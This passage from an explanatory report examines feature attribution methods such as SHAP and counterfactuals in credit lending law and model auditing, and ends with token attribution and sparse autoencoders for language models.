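In the circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to explain, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In the first endnote, it said that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, and that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

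"Approximate" describes LIME better than TreeSHAP, whose scores are exact once the lender has chosen the value function and background data. The lender still needs to check those choices, because recalculating the scores can't show that they answer the question in the regulation.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed the Bureau's statement about post-hoc methods but did not change the law the circular interpreted, so a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still violates Regulation B, whatever software produced them. In April 2026, the Bureau also changed how Regulation B treats disparate impact, which the National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). That change does not remove the duty to give reasons, which is in ECOA itself.

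States can add their own duties. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They would also have had to say how and to what degree the AI system contributed, which ECOA doesn't require. An amended version of the law takes effect in January 2027.

### Choosing the principal reasons

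Regulation B doesn't fix the number of reasons, but its official interpretations say that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score they used, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries. The circular pointed out that these factors explain the score but don't replace the reasons for the refusal.

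The interpretations also describe two acceptable ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

The earlier example of the lender's points system shows how much this choice can matter. The lender gives 1 point for each £1,000 of income and 1 point for each year at the current address, subtracts 5 for each missed payment, and requires 45 points. The table compares the refused applicant's points with plausible averages for the two groups.

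| | Applicant | All applicants | Difference | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | +5 | 45 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| Years at address | 4 | 5 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| Total | 34 | 35 | −1 | 45 | −11 |

The main reason is missed payments under the first method and income under the second. Both answers are acceptable under the regulation, so it allows the main reason to depend on the comparison group in at least this way.

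The differences in the table also equal the interventional SHAP scores for this points system, with each group in turn as the background data. This is a good legal argument for SHAP, because SHAP extends a calculation that regulators already accept to models that don't simply add up points. But the extension adds problems that a points system doesn't have, such as predictions for impossible combinations of features.

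### One refusal, from scores to letter

Suppose a bank's gradient boosting model predicts that an applicant has a 14% risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. The bank calculates interventional SHAP scores with applicants who just passed as the background data. Their average predicted risk is 9%, so the scores have to add up to 5 percentage points:

| Feature | Contribution to predicted risk (percentage points) |
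|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.6 |
| Income on tax return | +1.0 |
| Pay into bank account | +0.9 |
| Card balances | +0.8 |
| Number of open accounts | +0.7 |
| Age of oldest account | +0.5 |
| Years at address | 0 |
| Savings | −0.5 |

The bank drops the features that didn't raise the risk, ranks the rest and takes the top four: missed payments, income on the tax return, pay deposited into the bank account and card balances. It then matches each with a sentence from its list of standard reasons.

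If both income features match the sentence "insufficient income", the bank may add their scores together. Income then ranks first with 1.9, ahead of missed payments, and the number of open accounts moves into the free fourth place. This letter covers more of the model's reasons, but the applicant can no longer tell from it which income figure to check. The bank could avoid this by naming both figures in the same sentence.

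The failures described in earlier sections can change the letter at nearly every step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | The bank explains a retrained version, whose ranking may have flipped | The letter gives another model's reasons |
| Enter the applicant's data | SHAP receives grouped or rounded values | A real reason shrinks and drops off the list |
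| Choose the value function | Conditional SHAP credits a correlated feature that the model ignores | Years at address appears as a reason |
| Choose the background data | The bank compares the applicant with all applicants | Income disappears if the applicant earns more than average |
| Estimate the scores | The background sample is small | Card balances and open accounts swap places |
| Rank the features | Credit for income is spread over many similar features | Income disappears although it matters most |
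| Write the letter | The standard list has no matching sentence | The letter gives the closest available reason instead |

Listing years at address would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors in the scoring system. Choosing the closest sentence on a form breaks a different rule, because under the official comments a lender must modify the form if it doesn't include the factors actually used.

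The ranking problem is harder to notice because every score on the list may be correct. If the bank measured income in ten similar ways and each measure contributed 0.19 points, together they would add more risk than missed payments. But none would make the top four, so the bank would leave out a principal reason.

A swap between card balances and open accounts is less serious because their exact scores are so close that either could reasonably be listed fourth. Still, an applicant who received both letters would have good reason to wonder why they differed.

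Exact scores do not settle what makes a reason "principal". In the earlier example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a lender approves employed people with a clean payment record, and unemployed people with savings. SHAP gives an employed applicant with savings and missed payments a score of −0.25 for being employed, so a letter based on the scores would list employment as a reason for refusal. Employment did count against this applicant, because the lender would have approved them if they had been unemployed. Regulation B requires true reasons even when they look like mistakes, as this one does, and here the letter would expose a bad rule.

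### Whether an applicant can contest the decision

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that feature attributions don't protect people when the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The company can choose the method, its settings and the comparison data. A complex model's decision rarely has a single correct explanation, so the company can choose a convenient one without saying anything provably false. The recipient can't check it without access to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues (2026) also argue that such explanations don't enable people to contest decisions.

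The points system shows how this could happen even with an accepted method. Suppose the lender expects applicants to dispute their recorded incomes, and resolving those disputes takes staff time. It can leave income out of the letter by comparing this applicant with all applicants. Every number behind the letter would be correct, but an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it.

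A regulator could require lenders to choose an attribution method in advance and then check the scores against the model. Bordt and colleagues reply that an authority with access to the model can test it directly, and so doesn't need the company's explanation. This is a strong point about regulators, who can run thousands of test cases, but it matters less to a refused applicant, who has only the lender's letter.

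How much the letter helps depends on the grounds for the complaint. If the bank recorded an income of £4,000 instead of £40,000, an applicant whose letter lists income knows to check that figure. In the EU, the applicant can also find the error without an attribution, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, but the attribution would show which of perhaps hundreds of entries to check first.

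Attributions are much less useful if the complaint is that the bank misapplied its own rule, because the applicant would need to know the rule. They also can't justify a rule. A faithful score may show that the applicant's neighbourhood raised the predicted risk, but the applicant still has to argue that a lender shouldn't use neighbourhoods in this way. Explanation cards, which state how far the scores hold for similar inputs, would help more with a complaint that the rule was misapplied than with an objection to the rule itself.

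The argument that attributions can serve as workable reasons rests on their more limited purpose under US law. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models and reported the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some of the tools reliably identified features that drove refusals, even for complex models, but no tool was best on every test.

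This is evidence that complex models can sometimes yield usable reasons. But the tests compared tools under research conditions, where nobody gained from a misleading answer, so they don't address the objection from Bordt and colleagues. A lender would also need to repeat such tests on its own model, because a good result for one tool and model may not hold for others.

### Counterfactual explanations

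A counterfactual explanation comes closest to the Court of Justice's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case, because it gives different data that would have changed the result. It also takes the cut-off into account. Anyone with access to the model can verify it with a single run, which is simpler than any check available for SHAP scores.

Counterfactuals have an ambiguity of their own, since there are usually many of them. The applicant with 34 points needs 11 more, and could get them with:

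- an income of £51,000 instead of £40,000
- no missed payments and an income of £41,000
- 15 years at the current address instead of four.

Software often reports the smallest change to the applicant's record that would have changed the decision, but somebody has to decide how many pounds of income equal one missed payment. A lender could choose a scale that steers applicants towards changes it prefers. It could reduce this problem by reporting several options, but the letter would be longer.

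The change also has to be possible. Nobody can undo a missed payment, although it may disappear from the record after some years. Some refused applicants, including more than a fifth of those in the FICO data, could not reverse the decision through any feasible change. Telling them so may be useful, but it is not a counterfactual. A change that works today may also fail after the model is retrained, unless the bank promises to honour it.

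A counterfactual may also fail to give the reasons that US law requires. The applicant in the points example earns more than the average applicant, so by that comparison income isn't a reason for the low score, yet earning £11,000 more would still lead to approval. A lender that listed income only because raising it would help would be explaining how to get approved, whereas Regulation B requires the principal reasons for the denial. The lender could put those reasons and a tested counterfactual in the same letter, under separate headings.

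### Simpler models

A lender that uses a short points table doesn't need a separate procedure to find out what its model computes. The applicant can check the addition, see which entries matter and work out what would change the result. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use such models because, on structured data with meaningful features, they often predict about as well as complex ones. Where that is true, lenders and courts can't justify a complex model on the usual grounds that its accuracy is worth the loss of clarity.

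A simple model won't match a complex one's accuracy on every dataset, so a lender has to train both and compare them. If the complex model is more accurate, it would approve some applicants whom the simple one would refuse, and they might reasonably prefer approval to a clear explanation.

A simple model also leaves some questions about reasons open. In the points example, the same three-line formula produced two lists of reasons because it doesn't specify whom to compare the applicant with. A readable rule can still be unfair, and its features may not cause people to repay. The lender may also have to choose among several equally accurate simple models.

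Size also matters, because a decision tree with thousands of branches or a points table with 200 correlated features is simple only in a technical sense. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a lender couldn't satisfy the GDPR just by sending such a table to the applicant. A table with three features might be short and clear enough, if the lender included the applicant's own values and the cut-off.

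## Using attributions to audit a model

Auditors use feature attributions for at least three jobs: finding shortcuts that a model shouldn't rely on, finding discrimination, and checking whether the explanations a company gives its customers are true. The attributions are evidence about the model in the first two jobs, but in the third they are what the auditor has to verify.

### Planted shortcuts

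A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, a model trained to recognise disease in chest X-rays may rely on chest tubes, which show that doctors are already treating the patient.

The best-known success for attributions came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a model that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the pixels. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the two classes. But the result didn't show whether LRP would also highlight a watermark that didn't help distinguish the classes.

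In 2022, Wilming and colleagues found in tests on artificial data that popular attribution methods give high scores to suppressors, which are features unrelated to the outcome that help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose holiday spending raises everyone's card balance in December but has nothing to do with default. A good model for predicting default might subtract the typical December increase from the balance, so the month would get a non-zero score. The score would be faithful, since the model does use the month, but an auditor looking for shortcuts could mistake the month for one.

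Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the missing comparison with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data. In the shortcut version, 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the photos of each animal had it, and in the last version none did. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, on each version.

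The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random dog photo as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photo. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training photos | Tested on shortcut photos | Tested on balanced photos | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The models trained on the shortcut photos did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated the animal, so they clearly relied on it. The models trained on balanced photos did about equally well on all three tests. A useful attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the shortcut models than in the balanced ones.

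None of the five methods Clark and colleagues tested clearly distinguished models trained on photos with a watermark shortcut from models trained on balanced photos. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP and the older Deconvolution. When a test photo had a watermark, its pixels typically got about twice the average importance, whichever photos the model had trained on. Depending on the method, whether the test photo had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the model had trained on shortcut or balanced photos explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in models that had never seen one during training.

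The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to salience, or how much a part of the image stands out.

They then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new models. The photos looked the same, and the new models were about as accurate as the old ones. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that area instead of raising it. This is probably because these methods multiply a pixel's effect by its distance from a reference value. If the reference is zero, changing which colour counts as zero changes the explanation.

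A second experiment used 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. The team made brightness a shortcut by darkening half of the animal photos and lightening half of the vehicle photos. Models trained on these scored 96.8% on similar photos but only 64.3% when brightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in light photos and less in dark ones, regardless of training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave brightness slightly more importance in altered photos, but only for the models that had learned the shortcut.

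I think the conclusion that attributions depend little on the model is somewhat too strong. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. The watermark should usually push a shortcut model's prediction towards "dog", whereas it should have no consistent direction in a balanced model, so signed scores might have separated the two. Watermarks also made the models trained without them less accurate, so it was correct to give the watermark some importance in those models. The experiments were also limited to images, one type of network and the methods' default settings.

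An auditor could not have told from a highlighted watermark on one of these maps whether the model had learned a shortcut, but could have seen this immediately in the accuracy table.

### What human reviewers learn from attributions

Even a correct attribution helps an audit only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and had to choose which model in each pair would be more accurate in practice. One model had been trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

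Participants saw bar charts of feature importance. Some charts showed SHAP scores, and others showed the coefficients of two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso. As a placebo, one group saw random numbers in the same format. Half of the conditions used 19 numeric features, and the other half added eight more, most of them categorical.

| Explanation | Correct with 19 features | Correct with extra features | Overall |
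|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Random numbers couldn't help the placebo group choose a model, but the display also showed each model's error on the example. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten examples with 19 features and six of the ten with the extra features, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's results.

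SHAP beat the placebo by 9.3 percentage points with the extra features. Without a placebo group, the natural comparison would have been between SHAP's 69.5% and the 50% expected from guessing, which would have made the benefit look about twice as large. With 19 features, SHAP's advantage was only 3.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people in each condition.

These participants were novices, whereas most of the 37 people whom Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* knew machine learning, and five were professional fraud analysts. Most of the research team worked for Feedzai, a fraud detection company. The participants judged whether cases such as loan applications or card payments were risky, with the help of a model's risk score. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how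 they replaced missing features. They completed 3,735 reviews in total.

No version reliably made the reviewers more accurate, but several made them more confident. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the odds of a correct decision were almost unchanged, at 0.99 times those without an explanation (plausible range about 0.68 to 1.44, based on the reported standard error). If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, they could have been right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with conditional SHAP. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a modest one.

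Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was further from the truth. This fits the concern, though those cases may also have been harder to judge. The team also found that standard computer-based measures of explanation quality didn't predict which explanations people found clear. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

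Judging cases differs from auditing a model, and neither experiment involved professional auditors looking for a hidden fault. But both suggest that a company can't assume its reviewers will catch a model's mistakes just because they can see its SHAP scores.

### A zero score and unequal approval rates

A protected trait can have a SHAP score of zero even though the model uses a proxy for it, as in the earlier neighbourhood example. Suppose a lender starts each applicant at 60 points, subtracts 15 for living in the east of the city and 10 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 45. Its 1,000 applicants are split equally between two ethnic groups. Group 1 lives mostly in the east and Group 2 mostly in the west. Half of each group has missed a payment.

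| Area | Missed payment | Points | Decision | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | No | 60 | Approve | 50 | 200 |
| West | Yes | 50 | Approve | 50 | 200 |
| East | No | 45 | Approve | 200 | 50 |
| East | Yes | 35 | Refuse | 200 | 50 |

The lender approves 300 of the 500 people in Group 1 (60%) and 450 of the 500 in Group 2 (90%).

The average applicant has 47.5 points, so the SHAP scores of a refused applicant with 35 points add up to −12.5. Interventional SHAP gives −7.5 to the area, −5 to the missed payment and 0 to ethnicity. For a refused applicant in Group 1, conditional SHAP moves part of the area's score to ethnicity, so the area gets −5.25 and ethnicity gets −2.25.

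Neither version shows how large the gap in approvals is, because that also depends on the cut-off. If the lender required 50 points, it would approve 20% of Group 1 and 80% of Group 2. If it required only 35, it would approve everyone. The SHAP scores would be the same in all three cases, because they explain the points, not the decision. An auditor could calculate SHAP scores for the decision instead, but the interventional score for ethnicity would still be zero.

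The approval rates show the gap but not whether there is a good reason for it. Suppose that, wherever they live, 5% of applicants without a missed payment would default and 15% of those with one would. The lender then refuses 250 people in the east who are as likely to repay as 250 people it approves in the west. Of the 250 refused, 200 belong to Group 1. If living in the east did predict default, the same approval rates and SHAP scores would be easier to defend.

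### The change to US lending rules

For almost 50 years, US regulators treated a gap like this as possible evidence of illegal discrimination even if the lender didn't intend it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either has no legitimate justification or has a less discriminatory alternative. Regulation B called this the "effects test".

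The CFPB removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026 with an effective date of 21 July 2026. The Bureau argues that ECOA's text lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the original regulation rested only on the law's legislative history. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, the Bureau expects lower compliance costs but acknowledges that some consumers may face weaker legal protections or greater barriers to credit.

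The new rule still covers some proxies. According to the text quoted by the National Fair Housing Alliance in its lawsuit, neutral criteria can violate ECOA if they stand in for a protected trait and the lender designed or used them to favour or harm people because of that trait. In the example above, approval rates of 60% and 90% could previously have started a disparate-impact claim, and the lender would have struggled to justify using the area. Under the new rule, someone has to show that the lender used the area to disadvantage Group 1. A SHAP score of −7.5 shows that the area matters, but no attribution can show why the lender included it. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from emails and records of how the lender built the model.

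In the lawsuit, filed on 27 May 2026, the plaintiffs dispute the Bureau's reading. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and the plaintiffs argue that in a 1971 employment case the Supreme Court read the same phrase as referring to effects. They also point out that bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in Congress in 1995 and 1997.

Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination, and SolasAI also makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both say they have lost work because of the rule. According to the complaint, some lenders may also stop looking for unequal effects because they fear the Bureau would treat any attempt to reduce them as illegal discrimination.

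On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both suits also challenge changes to other parts of Regulation B. The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, so gaps in mortgage outcomes can still matter legally.

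### Checking the explanations themselves

A company that controls both its model and its explanation software can make the explanations look harmless, so an auditor needs a way to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders could check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that many people received.

An auditor can treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one person. For example, a letter might tell a rejected applicant that the lender refuses people with an income between £38,000 and £42,000, at least two missed payments and less than five years at their address. To check this, the auditor looks for other applicants in that region and counts how many the lender approved. The explanation fails if the lender approved more than a chosen share of them. The auditor wants to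 estimate how often the lender's explanations fail.

The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. If a region covers one in ten applicants, 1,000 letters will include about 100 people from it. If it covers one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 100,000 letters to find as many. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that combining evidence from different regions can't generally avoid this. For an accurate estimate, the number of records the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also gave a method that succeeds with about that many records.

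The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the number of features rises. If an explanation applies only to people in the middle half of each feature's range, and the features are independent, it covers about one person in 1,000 when there are ten features and one in a million when there are 20.

Making the regions larger can make the explanations wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the records lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation uses a straight boundary to describe the model near a point on the outer sphere, then either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the records in its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all records, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

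Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is too strong for a lender that uses a few features and broad rules, and they accept elsewhere in the paper that some explanations of simple tabular data can be checked. Their lower bound also describes a worst case. For every auditor there is a model and explanation that are difficult to audit, but a particular lender may not have them.

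The result doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores don't come with a region or a local rule. If anything, this makes them harder to check from outside. Günther and colleagues showed that, for deep decision trees, one applicant's exact SHAP scores are compatible with any pattern of predictions for a random sample of other people, so an auditor couldn't use those people's decisions to show that the scores were false.

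Trustworthy explanations may make a model easier to audit. In experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases remained difficult. But the paper leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor who suspects the company being audited can't assume its explanations are correct.

The limits on pooling apply to an auditor who receives a random sample of decisions. An auditor who can submit chosen records could create 100 applicants in the region and run them all through the model. With access to the model, the auditor can also recalculate a customer's SHAP scores. This requires the customer's original data, the value function, the background records and the exact version of the model that made the decision, since a retrained one may rank the features differently. If the company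 estimated the scores by sampling, the auditor needs to allow for noise before concluding from a small difference that the company's scores are false.

### Testing the model directly

Auditors can often answer their questions without attributions. The main alternatives need different kinds of access:

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one input in matched cases | Permission to submit chosen records | Whether that input changes a decision | Proxies, and features that can replace each other |
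| Compare outcomes by group | Decisions, repayments and group membership | Gaps in approvals and signs of unequal standards | The cause of a gap, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Retrain without a feature | The training data and procedure | What the lender would lose without it | How the current model uses it |
| Inspect the model and data | Full access | How the model calculates its output and what it learned from | The lender's intentions |

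The simplest test is to compare matched cases, which differ only in the feature being tested. In the lending example, changing only the area from east to west turns all 250 refusals into approvals. Changing only ethnicity has no effect, so an auditor who tests just the protected trait will miss the proxy, as interventional SHAP does. The test can also miss features when either one is enough to cause a refusal. If a lender refuses anyone with low income on their tax return or low pay into their bank account, correcting one may change nothing even though both matter. Changing both together would reveal their effect.

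The same approach can test a lender's staff. The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint describes a 2024 study in which the CFPB and the Justice Department sent Black and White testers, posing as well-qualified small business owners, to 23 financial institutions. Across 100 visits, Black testers got less encouragement to apply, and staff more often steered them towards products they hadn't requested. Attributions for a credit model would not have shown this treatment, because it happened before anyone applied.

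Outcome tests compare what happened to people after the decision. With the default rates assumed above, 6.7% of approved borrowers in Group 1 would default, compared with 9.4% in Group 2. The lower rate in Group 1 suggests that its members had to meet a stricter standard, which is true here. But default rates can also differ under a single standard, for example if one group has more applicants far above the cut-off. And the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor also may not know who belongs to each group, partly because Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*) limits the collection of some protected information.

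Retraining is the best way to look for a less discriminatory alternative. If the lender retrains the model without the area, it can no longer distinguish the 250 applicants with missed payments in the east from the 250 in the west, so it has to approve or refuse all 500. Either choice gives the two groups equal approval rates. The default rate among borrowers would be 10% if the lender approved all 500 and 5% if it refused them, compared with 8.3% now. But a retrained model might replace the area with another proxy, such as the applicant's nearest branch, so the auditor has to compare approval rates again.

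Full access lets an auditor run all of these tests and look for problems in the training data. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, counting the watermarks would have shown that 80% of the dog photos had one, compared with only 20% of the cat photos. But an auditor would first have to think of counting watermarks. Attributions can help by suggesting which features to test, even when they can't show that the model is misusing those features.

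## Attributions and internal explanations for large language models

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. A token attribution scores how much each token mattered to the output, so tokens take the place of features such as income. Researchers with access to the model can also try to explain its internals, the numbers it computes between input and output.

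The bias of impurity importance doesn't affect language models, because they contain no decision trees. But removing a word from the input raises the same problem as leaving out an applicant's income. Explanations of a model's internals can also change from run to run, and several can fit equally well.

### Scores for words

Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate letters from loan applicants, and one letter contains the sentence "I have never missed a payment". To find out how much "never" mattered, the bank can take the word out, run the model again and calculate the difference. The result depends on what takes the word's place. If the original rating is 7 out of 10, the scores might be:

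| What replaces "never" | New rating | Score for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the applicant admits to a missed payment | 3 | +4 |
| "rarely" | 5 | +2 |
| A blank, which leaves the model to infer a likely word | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| "not" | 7 | 0 |

Every score in the table could be exact, since each measures something different, as with SHAP's value functions. Deleting "payment" instead would leave a broken sentence of a kind the model rarely saw in training, so the change in output would partly reflect how the model reacts to strange input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to using random tokens, arbitrary masks and zeros as replacements in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

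*XU-RS* (2026) checks a ranking of tokens against chance. It replaces the top-ranked token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros, and compares the effect with the average effect of doing the same to 20 randomly chosen tokens. A larger effect for the top-ranked token shows that the ranking is better than random, but not what the model would have done without the word, because a list of zeros isn't the embedding of any word.

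Words can also substitute for each other, as near-duplicate features do when one is shuffled. If the letter adds "I always pay on time", removing either statement may barely change the output, although removing both would change it a lot.

Gradients measure the effect of a slight change to a token's embedding, so they don't require removing anything. But such a slight change doesn't turn one word into another, and people usually want to know the effect of a whole word. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient predicts this only if the model is roughly linear over the distance between words, such as from "never" to "always", and ordinary training does nothing to encourage that.

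Attention weights set how much information each token receives from the others in a model's attention layers. They are convenient to use as explanations because the model already computes them. A high weight shows where information came from, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it.

The information at a token's position may also have little to do with the token itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The model activated "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing this activity at the line break changed the last word of the poem, but the same change at other positions had no effect. A high attribution score for the line break would therefore be faithful, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

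Opening tokens can be just as hard to interpret. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the first token of the prompt got the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model. The lowest and highest rates came from two successive versions of Meta's Llama, each with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If a bank upgraded from one to the other, its explanations could change a great deal for reasons unrelated to what applicants wrote.

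### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test of attribution methods for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputed the attribution. If the map of important pixels hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. A second version of the test trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original model.

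Guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the random-weights test. Deconvolution was also one of the methods that couldn't separate the models in the watermark experiment. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the intended task.

Even a failed randomisation test can be hard to interpret. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image model left one method's ranking of pixels almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. But a measure of structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation gave only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cautions that similarity can stay deceptively high because some structure from the image survives the randomisation. A random network still responds to edges, so a faithful map of it may well show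 edges.

### Breaking internal activity into candidate concepts

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is a poor explanation. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the model's activity h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary:

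h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction and each z is its strength, which is zero for nearly all directions on any given token. Training commonly minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction and label it, for example, as "adverbs of frequency". They call these directions features, but the directions are not inputs to the model, so "candidate concepts" is a clearer name.

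In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's dictionary of concepts depends on its random seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. They then paired each concept in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two were similar enough (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) both in what activated them and in the direction they added.

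Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model with different random seeds shared only 42% of the 32,768 concepts in their dictionaries. For a dictionary of about 131,000 concepts from Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the concepts in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched concepts had convincing labels. One, for country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted when the concept was active. Longer training and an older autoencoder design increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a list of the concepts it really uses.

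In a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest that the missing concepts matter less than their number implies. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a concept reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the earlier study used a different model, layer and dictionary size. Most concepts reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable concepts barely affected the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones because the unstable ones were less active. The labels of unstable concepts also referred to word fragments more often.

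Taken together, the unstable concepts still covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. By analogy, one dictionary might describe applicants by their income and savings, and another by the sum and difference of those two amounts. The two dictionaries share no concepts but contain the same information. In such a case, a researcher can reasonably say that the model represents something in that region, but not that "savings" is the unit it works with.

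### When random networks score well

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to language models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 concepts from each autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the concept.

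In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave tokens a new random embedding each time they appeared, so that a word had no consistent representation.

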